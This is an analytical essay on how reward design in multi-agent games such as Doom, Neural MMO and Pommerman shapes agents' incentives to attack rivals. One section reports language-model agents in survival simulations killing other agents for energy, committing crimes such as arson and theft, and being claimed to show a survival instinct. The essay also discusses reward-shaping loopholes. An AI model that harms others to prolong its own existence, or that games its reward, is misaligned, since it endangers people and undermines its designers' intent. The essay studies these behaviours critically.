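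When Wu and Tian trained an agent directly on the contest map against eight built-in bots, it did not learn to play sensibly. They then started training on an easier map, against opponents that moved at a fifth of normal speed and had 40 health points instead of 100, and made both the map and the opponents harder as the agent improved.

The other remedy is shaping. Lample and Chaplot used two sets of shaping rewards because Arnold had two networks, one for fighting and one for exploring. The fighting network learned from the reward described earlier, which covered kills, suicides, items, health and ammunition. The exploring network trained without enemies. It received rewards for items and for the distance it covered, and a penalty for stepping on lava.

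In *Sample Factory*, Petrenko, Huang and colleagues (2020) trained later Doom agents on maps that human players use for competitive matches. These agents could also switch weapons and open doors. They received rewards for kills, damage to opponents and new types of weapon, and penalties for dying, losing armour and switching weapons too often.

The table compares these rewards with those of Gunner, an agent based on Arnold but with a deeper network (Sun and Zhang, *Gunner*, 2025).

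| Agent | Kill | Suicide | Death at another's hands | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arnold (fighting network) | Reward | Penalty | Only through lost health | Items; penalties for lost health and for shooting |
| Clyde | +10 | −10 | None | +1 for health, armour or ammunition |
| F1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | Items and movement; penalties for lost health, used ammunition, standing still and each action spent alive |
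| Sample Factory agents | Reward | Penalty | Penalty | Damage dealt, new weapons; penalties for lost armour and for switching weapons |
| Gunner | +10 | −12 | −10 | Items and movement; penalties for injury and for shooting |

Several of these rewards penalize death, which the frag score does not. In F1's training, the penalty for a death was as large as the reward for a kill, so V was at least 1 whenever being alive had any value, and trading a life for a kill could at best break even. F1 still won a contest in which such trades raised the score, and it died often in doing so.

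F1 also had a survival reward with the sign reversed, a penalty of 0.008 for every action it spent alive. Wu and Tian added this to make it explore and meet more enemies. After 125 actions, or somewhat more than ten seconds, these penalties added up to the penalty for one death. They may have contributed to F1's habit of always moving towards the next fight. An early version of F1, trained only on the easier map, stayed in one place on the contest map and ambushed whoever passed. It averaged 3.6 frags in test matches where the final version averaged 10.7.

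Bonuses of this kind can also reward behaviour nobody wants, and only a special form of shaping is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. F1 earned 0.15 for each unit of ammunition it picked up and lost 0.04 for each unit it used. An agent could therefore gain 0.11 by collecting a round and firing it at a wall, and doing this nine times would earn about as much as a kill. F1 did not learn to do this. Its makers observed that it mostly ignored ammunition, which shows that a reward table alone is not a reliable guide to what an agent will do.

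Penalties for shooting also caused problems. Lample and Chaplot's first agents fired constantly, which could hit an enemy that happened to walk into the line of fire. The agents kept firing when the penalty for using ammunition was small, and never fired when it was large. Ratcliffe and colleagues also report that Clyde stopped shooting when they penalized it. Lample and Chaplot concluded that their agents could not reliably recognise an enemy. They added a second training task, in which the network had to detect whether an enemy was on the screen, and performance improved greatly.

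Some of what looks like reckless killing by these bots comes from their poor ability to recognise opponents on screen. In Track 1 of the 2017 contest, Marvin fired almost half of its shots with no opponent in view, and Arnold2 more than a third. Wydmuch and colleagues note that human players hardly ever do this, and one of the organisers could consistently beat every bot in the contest.

Petrenko and colleagues left part of the choice of reward to the training process. They trained eight agents at a time, each with its own weights for the various rewards. Every so often, they slightly altered the weights of the weaker agents and replaced the worst agents with copies of better ones. They judged the agents by a measure separate from these rewards. Against Doom's built-in bots, the measure was the number of kills, because the agents soon won every match and could no longer be ranked by wins.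 In duels between agents, it was whether an agent outscored its opponent.

The agents trained against built-in bots won their deathmatches by an average of 80.5 kills to 12.6. But in 100 duels between the best agent from each population, the one trained against other learning agents won 78, lost 3 and tied 19. Its training had differed in both the opponents and the reward, which counted wins instead of kills, so the result can't be credited to the reward alone. Petrenko and colleagues attribute it to the opponents, saying the bot-trained agent had learned to beat one type of bot and little else.

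### Newer agents

Shooter agents of the past two years still learn mostly from rewards for kills, combined with other rewards and penalties. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) describes the typical reward in Doom deathmatches as a mix of points for kills and penalties for things like self-damage. *Reinforcement Learning Agent for a 2D Shooter Game* (2025) reports a familiar problem in a simpler game. The agent was at first rewarded only for hits and eliminations, so it went long periods without feedback. The agent's designers then added more frequent rewards and had it imitate recorded play.

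Gunner, an agent built with current methods, averaged 345 kills, 33 suicides and 119 deaths in fifteen-minute matches. On the old score, which is kills minus suicides, that gave it 312 frags. The weakest of the six agents compared had the fewest deaths, 98, but only 91 frags. Sun and Zhang attribute its low score to its staying in one small area, where it met few enemies. The frag count gives no credit for avoiding death in this way. Their training reward is stricter than the frag count they use to judge the agents, because it subtracts as much for a death as it adds for a kill.

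With enough computing power, shaping may become unnecessary. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an agent for a two-player strategy game that learned entirely by playing against itself, without shaping rewards or human examples, and then held the top of the public rankings over two months. However, that agent learned to win rather than to kill, and its game does not require aiming a rocket from screen images.

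When killed agents respawn, designers still have to discourage spawn camping, in which agents wait where opponents reappear so they can kill them again for more points. *MARL-BattleGrounds* (2026) introduces a team deathmatch in which a kill earns the team one point, or two if the victim dies in its own "Red Zone". Dead agents return together in waves every five time steps. To prevent spawn camping, the game hides returning agents from their enemies for three time steps and makes them impossible to target.

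Kill rewards can also vary by victim. *Player-1* (2026) tests an agent on ten Doom maps, including a deathmatch against six types of computer-controlled enemies, where each kill earns between 1 and 10 points depending on the enemy's type. By the b/V rule, the agent can accept ten times as many deaths per kill when hunting the most valuable type as when hunting the least valuable. On two of the other maps, the agent gains 1 point for every kill and loses 1 when it dies, so an attack that is certain to kill the agent is worthwhile only if it expects more than one further kill from it.

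## When does an agent paid only to stay alive attack others?

The Doom bots earned a point for every kill, so they had reason to shoot almost anyone they met. An agent rewarded only for staying alive benefits from another's death only if that death helps it live longer. In the survival duel, killing a rival could help only by stopping it from shooting. In games with food, equipment or a closing border, a rival's death can help in other ways too.

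### How a rival's death can lengthen an agent's life

| What the death does | What the game must contain | When the death doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| Removes a threat | Rivals that can hurt the agent and are likely to meet it | The rival is peaceful, harmless or out of reach |
| Frees food or water | A supply too small for everyone who draws on it | There is plenty, or someone else takes the victim's share |
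| Yields loot | Supplies, equipment or experience that pass to the killer and help it survive | The killer has no use for them, or could get them without a death |
| Frees room in a shrinking zone | A safe area too small for the players left, who block one another's way | The area still has room for everybody |

Some of these benefits don't last. If the game replaces dead players, a newcomer soon eats the food the dead player would have eaten. Other benefits don't require a death. An agent that shoots at a rival to drive it off a patch of food gains the same food whether the rival dies or flees for good.

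A shrinking zone can lead to fighting in two ways. It can become too small to hold everyone, so that some players have to stand outside and take damage. Long before that, it brings players within range of one another, which makes each a greater threat to the rest. Killing then removes a threat, though players who could trust one another not to attack could share the zone. A roomy arena has space for everyone and doesn't force players into range, which fits Fanti's judgement that attacking brings little advantage there.

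### How much risk an attack is worth

A simple rule, derived here and not a published result, shows when these benefits justify a fight. Suppose other dangers kill the agent with probability h₀ at each step, and a living rival adds hᵣ. If these probabilities stay constant, the agent can expect to live 1/(h₀ + hᵣ) more steps with the rival around and 1/h₀ without it. Let q be the chance that the agent dies in the attack, and suppose that otherwise the rival dies. Attacking pays if

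(1 − q)/h₀ > 1/(h₀ + hᵣ),

which simplifies to

q < hᵣ/(h₀ + hᵣ).

The right-hand side is the rival's share of the total danger. With h₀ = 0.01 and hᵣ = 0.01, the rival's death would raise the agent's expected life from 50 steps to 100, so the agent should attack if its risk of dying in the attack is below 1/2. If hᵣ is only 0.001, the rival's death would raise expected life from about 91 steps to 100, and the limit drops to 1/11.

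The rule assumes that the attack takes no time and always kills one of the two, that nobody replaces the rival, and that the match has no time limit. It also treats the rival's behaviour as fixed, although the duel showed that a rival may shoot only because it expects to be shot at. Discounting, which the rule leaves out, makes the agent more cautious because the danger of the attack is immediate and the extra life comes later. With γ = 0.99, the limits in the two examples fall from 1/2 to about 1/3 and from 1/11 to about 1/21.

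Crowds have a similar effect. If ten rivals each add 0.01, removing one leaves the danger from the other nine, so it is worth a risk of only 1/11. The agent bears the whole risk of the attack but shares the benefit with everyone else the victim might have killed.

Loot can make even a harmless rival worth attacking. If the victim's supplies would add L steps to the agent's expected life of 1/h₀ steps, the agent can accept a risk of dying in the attack of up to L/(1/h₀ + L). If loot adds 10 steps to an expected 100, the limit is again 1/11.

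### Neural MMO

In Neural MMO, a research platform modelled on massively multiplayer online games, large populations of agents forage and fight on a map of square tiles. *Neural MMO* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2019) introduced the platform with a reward of 1 for each tick (time step) an agent stayed alive, discounted at γ = 0.99. The later version, described in *The Neural MMO Platform for Massively Multiagent Research* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2021), has a default reward of −1 for dying and 0 otherwise. With discounting and no time limit, the two rewards create the same incentive, as shown earlier.

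In the 2019 version, agents start with 32 units of food, 32 of water and 10 health points. They use one unit of each supply per tick and lose one health point per tick when either runs out, or two when both do. An agent that finds nothing therefore dies after about 37 ticks. The map's water never runs out, but a forest tile yields 5 units of food and then takes 40 ticks on average to grow back, with a 2.5% chance each tick. To eat one unit per tick, an agent therefore needs at least eight forest tiles. A rival's death frees roughly that many, but only briefly, because one new agent enters each tick while the population is below its cap.

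Agents can attack in three ways. A melee attack does 10 points of damage to an agent on a neighbouring tile, enough to kill an unhurt opponent. A ranged attack does 2 points at up to two tiles, and a mage attack does 1 point at up to three tiles and freezes the target for two ticks. New arrivals are immune for 15 ticks, to prevent spawn camping.

Each point of damage also transfers one unit of food and one of water from the target to the attacker, which Suarez and colleagues added as an incentive to fight. A melee kill brings up to ten ticks' worth of supplies, but these lengthen the attacker's life only if it would otherwise have run short of food or water. Because the transfer happens with the damage, the victim's death brings no extra supplies, though it does remove a competitor and a threat.

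#### Avoidance and spreading out

The clearest results from 2019 show agents avoiding each other. When there were more agents on a map, they explored more of it, spreading out to avoid competition. When up to eight separate populations trained together, each tended to settle in its own region.

The agents' own estimates show the same thing. Each agent's network learned to predict the agent's discounted remaining lifetime, and the researchers mapped how this prediction changed when they placed a hypothetical second agent at various positions nearby. After only a few minutes of training, the maps showed a bull's-eye pattern of avoidance around the agent. OpenAI, where Suarez did the work as an intern, reports that in later training with combat, agents came to value useful attack distances and angles of approach.

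The designers had deliberately made melee too strong, so whoever struck first won. Agents learned to keep their distance and to move in and out at the edge of their attack range. When populations trained with combat met populations trained only to forage in a world that allowed fighting, the combat-trained populations won easily.

These experiments provide less evidence about whether agents would choose to attack. The paper lists a "pass" option for movement but none for attacks, and in the main combat experiments a fixed rule aimed each attack at the agent with the lowest health. An agent next to another apparently could not refrain from attacking, though it could choose how close to get and which attack to use.

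#### From foraging to fighting

In the 2021 version, agents also choose their targets. The world contains scripted characters too, some of which flee when attacked and some of which hunt. Agents gain combat experience and armour by defeating them. Well-fed agents regain health.

Suarez and colleagues trained agents on maps of 128 by 128 tiles, with up to 256 agents at a time and a penalty for dying as the only reward signal. The agents first learned to forage and explore. Then they learned to fight one another, and average lifetimes fell. Finally they learned to target the scripted characters that don't fight back, which gave them equipment at little risk.

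| Trained agents, each tested among copies of itself | Average lifetime in ticks | Average kills of other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Small maps, foraging only | 132 | 0 |
| Small maps, with combat | 52 | 1.00 |
| Large maps, foraging only | 356 | 0 |
| Large maps, with combat | 57 | 0.96 |

An agent can die only once, so an average of about one kill per agent means that other agents caused nearly all the deaths. Even so, the hazard rule gives an agent just a modest reason to attack any particular neighbour. If ten neighbours pose equal shares of the danger, removing one is worth a risk of dying of about 1 in 10. Attacking to remove a threat would therefore make sense mainly when it is fairly safe, for example when the agent can strike first or the target is weak.

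Each agent met copies of itself, so the fighters faced a much more dangerous world than the foragers did, and their shorter lifetimes don't mean that they played badly. In the 2019 tournaments, fighters beat foragers. Together, the table and the tournaments suggest the same trap as in the survival duel, where both players lived longer if neither fought. The comparison is loose because the two sets of experiments used different rules.

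It is also unclear why the agents fought. In the 2021 version, a kill could remove a threat, free up food and bring combat experience, and the researchers did not disable these benefits one at a time.

A survival reward did not always produce fighting. In another experiment, 128 agents played in teams of four that shared rewards. The agents learned nothing significant until the researchers added a reward for attacking and turned off combat between teammates. Even then, the teams only learned to split into pairs and fight other pairs.

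### What the competitions rewarded

Two contests in 2022 used Neural MMO but scored teams differently. In both, 16 teams of eight agents shared a map of 128 by 128 tiles. The first was held at the IJCAI conference and hosted on the platform AIcrowd. According to AIcrowd's published rules, a match lasted 1,024 ticks and a team could earn up to 84 points for exploring, foraging, equipment and defeating other players. Teams earned no points just for staying alive.

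*Benchmarking Robustness and Generalization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of a competition that awarded points for kills. A team got 4 points if one of its agents defeated one player, 10 if it defeated three and 21 if it defeated six. Further kills added nothing to the score, so killing was an end in itself only up to the sixth. A separate award for the most kills gave some entrants a reason to continue.

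Some teams earned almost the same total, close to 69 points, in different ways. The team zhangzhang relied mainly on killing other players and had poor equipment, while kongkong did especially well at foraging and equipment. Because several activities earned points, teams could do well without specialising in fighting.

The second contest, held at the NeurIPS conference, rewarded kills as well as survival, although *The NeurIPS 2022 Neural MMO Challenge* (Liu, Suarez and colleagues, 2023) says that it set no explicit task and asked agents only to survive as long as possible. The team that survived longest got 10 points, the next seven got 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1, and the rest got none. A team also got half a point for each opponent it finished off, so 20 kills were worth as much as surviving longest.

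#### The closing fog

The NeurIPS contest also added a shrinking safe zone. From tick 240, fog closed in by one tile every 16 ticks, and agents in it took more damage the further they were from the safe zone. If the fog started at the edge of the map, the safe zone was about 30 tiles across by tick 1,024, or one eighteenth of its original area.

Even then it contains about 900 tiles, and the contest began with only 128 agents. Some terrain is impassable and two agents can't share a tile, but until very late, lack of room can't have been the main reason to fight. The fog mattered earlier because it brought teams together. If crowding raises the danger a rival poses from 0.001 to 0.01 per tick while other dangers stay at 0.01, the acceptable risk under the hazard rule rises from 1/11 to 1/2.

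Liu and colleagues report that most entrants played cautiously because they thought the 10 points for surviving longest would give them a decisive lead. But cautious teams could be at a disadvantage once fighting became inevitable late in the match. The winner, realikun, sought out fights, became much stronger than most of its opponents, and could then defeat them and survive to the end.

Of the other two leading entries, doublez avoided unnecessary fights and rarely took on powerful scripted characters. Passerby was more aggressive and earned more points from combat than doublez, but it took more damage and survived less well. Aggression therefore helped realikun but didn't guarantee survival.

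The organisers' practice opponents included an avoidant type they called "coward". It moved quickly to the edge of the map for a survival advantage and sniped at approaching opponents for points. It did not attack stronger rivals first.

This contest can't show how much the fog increased fighting, because the organisers changed the weapons, equipment, trading and scoring at the same time. Realikun's aggression may have helped it survive, but its kills also earned points directly.

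#### Survival as a means to other tasks

In the 2023 contest, survival now mattered only as a means of completing tasks. *Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (Choe, Suárez and colleagues, 2025) reports that each of 128 agents received a task, such as reaching a place, acquiring an item or defeating other agents. The score was the share of tasks completed. The two winning entries completed about 25% in the final round, compared with 6% for the organisers' baseline.

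Across 86 submissions, the ranking by average lifespan closely matched the ranking by tasks completed, with a correlation of 0.91. This could be because living longer gives an agent more time for its tasks, or because more capable agents are better at both surviving and completing tasks.

The two winning entries still rewarded some fighting in training. Yao Feng rewarded damage dealt, and Takeru kept a baseline reward for producing varied game events, including damage. Takeru's makers also tried discouraging their agents from harming other players so that they would live longer, but this brought no significant improvement. Yao Feng's makers found it useful to block attacks on scripted characters that fight back when provoked, because these attacks often got their agents killed.

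### Language models that attack without a reward

The agents described so far learned from rewards in the game. Researchers have also put language models into survival simulations without training them there. A prompt describes the world and the possible actions, and the model picks an action at each step. The model gets no reward for kills or for staying alive, so any attacks come from its earlier training and the prompt.

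In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) used a world based on Sugarscape, a classic simulation in which agents gather resources on a grid. An agent uses 2 units of energy when it moves and 1 when it stays put, and it dies when it runs out. In the harshest test, two agents start next to each other with 20 units each, and there is no other energy in the world.

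The researchers gave the agents no goal in the prompt, but told them they could share energy and could "attack and kill other agents in your local view to get their energy". In a separate test, the researchers told a single agent to fetch treasure and warned it that the way led through deadly poison.

| Model | Trials with an attack | The same, when told it was a game | Trials in which it shared energy | Followed the order through poison |
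|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 83% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |

The researchers conclude that training on human writing gives models a survival instinct. But in the two-agent test, killing the other agent was an easy way to live longer. Nothing in the prompt indicated that an attack could fail or harm the attacker, and the victim's energy could nearly double the attacker's remaining life. An agent concerned only with its own survival should have attacked in every trial, but five of the eight models never did.

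The poison test results don't fit a general survival instinct either. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half its trials, yet always obeyed the order to walk into the poison. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually refused the poison but gave away energy it needed to stay alive.

The experiments also seem to have used only six trials per condition, since every rate is a multiple of one sixth. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five trials, but in only one after the researchers added a sentence saying it was a player in a simulation game. A difference that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The prompt's wording may matter in other ways too. The researchers got similar results when they replaced "attack and kill" with milder words, but that doesn't test the effect of telling agents that attacks bring energy.

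#### When attacking is dangerous

Attacks were much rarer in a world where the attacker could die. In *Emergent Kin-Based Behavior in LLM Artificial Societies*, Moroni, Prefumo and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-4o mini in another version of Sugarscape, starting with 50 agents. The loser of a fight dies, and the winner takes all its sugar. The agent with more sugar almost always wins, but agents don't know this and can't see how much sugar their neighbours have.

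Agents attacked in about 1.2% of 376,419 opportunities. The rate was 1.4% when an attack offered more sugar on average than foraging, and 1.0% when it didn't. Agents chose to attack in 4–5% of decisions when sugar was scarce and 2–3% when it was plentiful.

Attackers won 58.5% of their fights, so a typical attack carried a 41.5% chance of death. An attack at that risk would improve expected survival only if winning lengthened the attacker's remaining life by more than 71%. It was therefore sensible in many situations to attack rarely.

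The prompt in this experiment said that genetic difference between agents makes them more aggressive towards each other. This hint had little effect, as genetic difference explained less than 0.1% of the variation in attacks.

#### Scarcity and other actions

*The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (Pasichnyk, 2026) tested whether less food leads to more killing by varying how much food each agent needed per turn. Sixteen Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents could gather, trade, rest, train or attack, and the prompt contained no advice on strategy. Each run lasted up to 60 turns.

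With a need of 2 units per turn, two runs produced 76 and 85 attacks. The number fell steadily as the need rose, to 19 at 7 units, but there the agents died so quickly that the run lasted only 20 turns. As a share of all actions, attacks fell much less, from about 12–13% at the lowest need to 9% at the highest.

Food was short even in the mildest setting, where eight food sites each produced 3 units per turn, enough for twelve of the sixteen agents at 2 units each. Only three or four agents survived to the end, so shortage alone doesn't account for all the deaths. Some agents may have foraged badly, and others died in fights.

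In another run, agents needed little food and could also reproduce and send messages. No agent attacked another in 40 turns. Pasichnyk attributes this to competition for mates replacing the struggle to survive, but this run also used a smaller map and a newer version of the simulation, and a single run isn't enough to tell which change mattered.

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a more explicit reason to fight. In its game, agents build industry and military strength, and a stronger agent can seize a weaker one's industry. The agents attacked more when they could see their neighbours' resources, yet more of them survived together. Because competition is one of the game's stated aims, these attacks are weaker evidence of what models do when nobody asks them to compete.

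The largest differences between models appeared in Emergence World, a simulated town built by Emergence AI. Euronews (2026) reports that agents had to earn energy and could die if they ran out or if the town council voted against them. Grok 4.1 agents committed 183 crimes and were all dead within four days. Gemini 3 Flash agents committed more than 680 crimes in 15 days. GPT-5 mini agents committed only two, but they neglected to keep up their energy and all died within seven days.

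These counts include nonviolent crimes. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) later recreated the town, and the crimes available there included punching, intimidation, theft and arson. The paper also notes that Emergence AI ran only one town per model, too few to separate a model's habits from chance. Its own experiments with Grok 4.20 used 95 runs.

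## Why does ranking turn a rival's loss into one's own gain?

An agent rewarded for rank has a more general reason to favor a rival's losses than an agent rewarded for survival. The players' rank rewards add up to a fixed total, so when one player can expect less, the others together can expect more. In a two-player game, the other player gets all of that gain, but with more players, the one who caused the loss may get little or none of it.

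### Two players

Let u₁ and u₂ be the payoffs of two players in a constant-sum game, so that u₁ + u₂ = C however the match ends. Since the total is the same in every outcome, it is also the same on average:

E[u₁] + E[u₂] = C.

Now suppose that player 1 does something that lowers player 2's expected payoff by d. Player 1 could expect C − E[u₂] before, and can now expect

C − (E[u₂] − d) = C − E[u₂] + d,

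which is exactly d more. The proof uses only the fixed total, so it holds for any weapons and any level of skill.

The loss d is the net fall in the rival's expected payoff, counting everything that follows from the action. An attack that exposes the attacker to return fire may raise the rival's expected payoff, in which case d is negative and the attacker's own expected payoff falls. Because d measures payoff rather than health, wounding a rival who was certain to lose anyway gains the attacker nothing.

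The simplest case is a game with one point at stake. *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) trained agents on the table-tennis video game Pong, with +1 for the player who scores and −1 for the other. Here C is 0, and each player's reward is the negative of the other's.

A rank reward doesn't distinguish between getting better and making the rival worse. Suppose a duelling agent has an even chance of winning and could raise it to 60% either by putting on armour or by breaking its rival's gun. The reward gives it no reason to prefer one to the other, so which it learns will depend on which is easier to discover and carry out.

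The agent also earns the same reward if its rival fails on its own. Kartal, Hernandez-Leal and Taylor (2019), in *Action Guidance with MCTS for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents for a two-player version of Pommerman, a game in which players try to blow each other up with bombs. They call its rewards deceptive because an agent often wins when its opponent accidentally blows itself up. Training then reinforces whatever the winner was doing at the time.

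A designer who wants to weight attack and defence differently needs a reward that depends on more than who wins. *FightLadder* (2024), a benchmark based on fighting games, offers two rewards. One is +1 for winning and −1 for losing. The other is a weighted sum of the damage an agent deals and the damage it takes, with a bonus for winning and a penalty for losing. If damage dealt counts twice as much as damage taken, an agent earns reward by trading equal damage with its rival, even if that doesn't help it win. The designer can change the weights to make the agent more or less aggressive. The win-or-lose reward has no such weights, so lowering the rival's chance of winning by one percentage point is always worth as much as raising the agent's own by one point.

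### More than two players

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, define a many-player game as zero-sum if all the payoffs together always add up to zero. The definition doesn't require payoffs to balance between any particular two players. If one player's expected payoff falls by d, all we know is that the changes for the other n − 1 players add up to d. On average each of them gains

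d/(n − 1),

and the attacker gets exactly this much if all of them benefit equally.

In a game with more than two players, the gain from a rival's loss often doesn't go to the attacker. If a third player has almost no chance of winning, the attacker gains nearly all of what the rival loses, as in a duel. But an attacker can also end up worse off. Suppose three players each have a one-third chance of winning, and one attacks another. The fight leaves both badly wounded, with a 20% chance each, and the uninjured player's chance rises to 60%. The attacker and the victim have each lost about 13 percentage points, and the bystander has gained about 27.

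Hughes and colleagues analyse a game, Odd One Out, in which an attacker can gain nothing from a rival's loss. Three players each choose one of two actions, and a player whose choice differs from both of the others takes the whole prize. Suppose the first two players have chosen A and the third B, so that the third would win. If the first player switches to B, the second becomes the odd one out and takes the whole prize instead of the third.

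With three players, two can also gain together at the expense of the third. This is impossible in the last-standing duel, where one player's gain from a truce was the other's loss. In a second game, Matching, the odd one out gets nothing and the other two get half the prize each, while three identical choices give everyone a third. If one player always chooses A, the other two do best by both choosing B, but a player who chooses B alone gets nothing. When Hughes and colleagues let two agents learn independently against a player who always chose A, both settled on A unless both started out choosing B. Among 1,000 randomly generated three-player games, 54% contained a dilemma of this kind.

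*Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests* (Konrad, 2000) compares lobbyists who promote their own cause with lobbyists who damage a rival's, and concludes that sabotage is a "small number" phenomenon. *Sabotage in Contests* (Amegashie, 2013) explains that this is due to what Konrad calls the dispersion effect. Extra effort benefits only the player who makes it, but weakening a rival benefits everyone else in the contest, so each player's share of the benefit shrinks as the number of players grows.

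In a common model of contests, a player's chance of winning is its own strength divided by the combined strength of all players. If four players each have a strength of 10, each has a 25% chance. A player who adds one point to its own strength raises its chance to 26.8%. If it takes one point from a rival instead, its chance rises only to 25.6%, and the other two players' chances rise by the same amount. The player therefore gains almost three times as much by improving itself as by harming a rival. With only two players, the gains would be about equal. *Competition and Collaboration in Crowdsourcing Communities* (2024) uses a model of this type for contests whose entrants evaluate each other, and likewise finds that entrants have more to gain from promoting themselves than from sabotaging others.

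### Paying for relative score

Some rewards depend on how far ahead an agent is as well as on whether it is ahead. If player i has the score sᵢ, its reward can be its own score minus the average of its rivals' scores:

rᵢ = sᵢ − (1/(n − 1)) Σ sⱼ, with the sum over all j other than i.

These rewards add up to zero because each player's score is added in full to its own reward, and 1/(n − 1) of it is subtracted from the reward of each of the n − 1 other players. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes how OpenAI used this kind of subtraction for two opposing teams.

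In an n-player match, an agent raises its reward by d if it scores d more points, and by d/(n − 1) if it lowers one rival's score by d. With four players, lowering a rival's score by three points is therefore worth as much as scoring one. In any constant-sum game, when one player's reward falls by d, the others gain d/(n − 1) on average. Here each of them gains exactly that much, because the formula divides the loss equally among them.

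Relative success also matters in evolution, where a trait spreads if its bearers do better than the rest of the population. Schaffer's *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* (1988) extended the concept of an evolutionarily stable strategy from infinite to finite populations. In a group of n animals, each has n − 1 rivals, so harming one of them lowers the rivals' average success by 1/(n − 1) of the harm. The resulting advantage is noticeable in a small group but approaches zero as n grows.

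### Four equal players

If the last player standing receives a reward of 1, the first death among four equally good players raises each survivor's expected payoff from 1/4 to 1/3. The victim loses 1/4 and each survivor gains 1/12, so the two bystanders gain as much as the attacker without taking any risk.

How much risk is the attack worth? Suppose that it always kills the target and also kills the attacker with probability c. Suppose too that the survivors remain equally good, and that an attacker who holds back keeps its chance of 1/4. Attacking pays if

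(1 − c) × 1/3 > 1/4,

that is, if c is below 1/4. When c is exactly 1/4, the attacker's chance of winning is still 1/4, while each bystander's has risen to 3/8. The victim's whole loss has gone to the two players who stayed out of the fight.

For n players the condition is (1 − c)/(n − 1) > 1/n, which simplifies to

c < 1/n.

In a match of a hundred players, an attack is worth making only if the attacker's risk of dying is at most 1 in 100. That limit rises to 1 in 3 with three players left and 1 in 2 with two. The limit for two players assumes that neither gets a reward if both die. In the earlier version of the duel, where each player got half the reward if both died, any risk short of certain death was worth taking.

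Payments for lower places make attacking somewhat more attractive. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for first to fourth place, a kill raises a surviving attacker's expected payoff from 1.5 to 2. If attacker and target die together, they split the last two places and get 0.5 each. Attacking then pays if

(1 − c) × 2 + c × 0.5 > 1.5,

or c < 1/3. For n players with evenly spaced payoffs the limit is 1/(n − 1). It is higher than under the last-standing reward because an attacker that dies still gets something.

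The limit depends heavily on the rule for joint deaths. If the attacker counts as having outlived its target, it finishes third with a payoff of 1, and the limit rises to 1/2. If both count as last and get nothing, the limit falls to 1/4.

Multiplying all the payoffs by the same number doesn't affect these limits. *ArenaRL* (2026), a method for training agents on open-ended tasks, uses the same evenly spaced payoffs on a scale from 1 to 0, so four ranked attempts at a task would earn 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. But a rank reward makes harming a rival useful only in games where players can do so. If the attempts cannot affect one another, the only way to move up is to do the task better.

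### When the killer collects the whole loss

If the score is kills minus deaths instead, the killer gains a point, the victim loses one, and nobody else's score changes. These payoffs also add up to zero, but they balance within each pair of players, so the killer gains everything the victim loses, however many others are in the match.

The table compares the three rewards in a four-player match. The gains shown are for an attacker that survives. The figures for kills minus deaths cover only this exchange.

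| Reward | Victim's loss | Attacker's gain | Each bystander's gain | Attacking pays if c is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for the last survivor | 1/4 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/4 |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 by place | 3/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Kills minus deaths | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

All three games are constant-sum, yet an agent scored on kills minus deaths should accept three or four times as much risk as agents in the other two. A fixed total guarantees that somebody gains when a player loses, but the incentive to attack is stronger when more of that gain goes to the attacker.

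### The same argument about workplaces

Economists have made this argument about employees who compete for promotion. Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, observed that a worker whose pay depends on comparison with colleagues can get ahead by doing better work or by making theirs worse. *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015) explains that this is because the contestants' chances of winning always add up to 1. Lazear's remedy was to narrow the gap between the winner's pay and the losers', though this also weakens the incentive to work hard. *Sabotage in Tournaments* reports a laboratory experiment in which both effort and sabotage were higher when the gap was wider. The remedy works because effort and sabotage have drawbacks for workers, and a smaller prize may no longer be worth them. An agent whose only reward is its rank has no such drawbacks to weigh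 against the prize, so it would choose the same actions even if the prize were a tenth as large.

### Where the equivalence fails

Draws are the most common exception, because they can change the total payoff. *Pommerman* (Resnick, Eldridge and colleagues, 2018) introduced a bomb game for four players in which the last one standing wins. A match has no winner if time runs out or if the last players die on the same turn. *Decision-making with Speculative Opponent Models* (2022) uses a version that stops after 1,000 steps and gives each player a reward of +1 for winning and −1 otherwise, so the payoffs add up to −2 if somebody wins and −4 if nobody does. Resnick and colleagues report that when four copies of the game's standard scripted player compete, each wins only about 20% of matches, so roughly one match in five has no winner.

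If t is the chance of a draw, the players' chances of winning add up to 1 − t. An attack that takes ten percentage points from a rival's chance of winning and adds them to the chance of a draw therefore benefits nobody. Even two opponents then share an interest in avoiding a draw. If a win is worth 1 and a loss or a draw is worth −1, both would rather toss a coin for the win, which is worth 0 on average. A player about to lose gains nothing by blowing up its rival along with itself, although this lowers the rival's reward from 1 to −1.

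Under these payoffs, staying alive without killing the opponent is no better than dying. Kartal and colleagues tested a planning program against an opponent that never moved. The program seldom blew itself up, but it often ran out of time before killing the opponent, and each of those draws earned −1.

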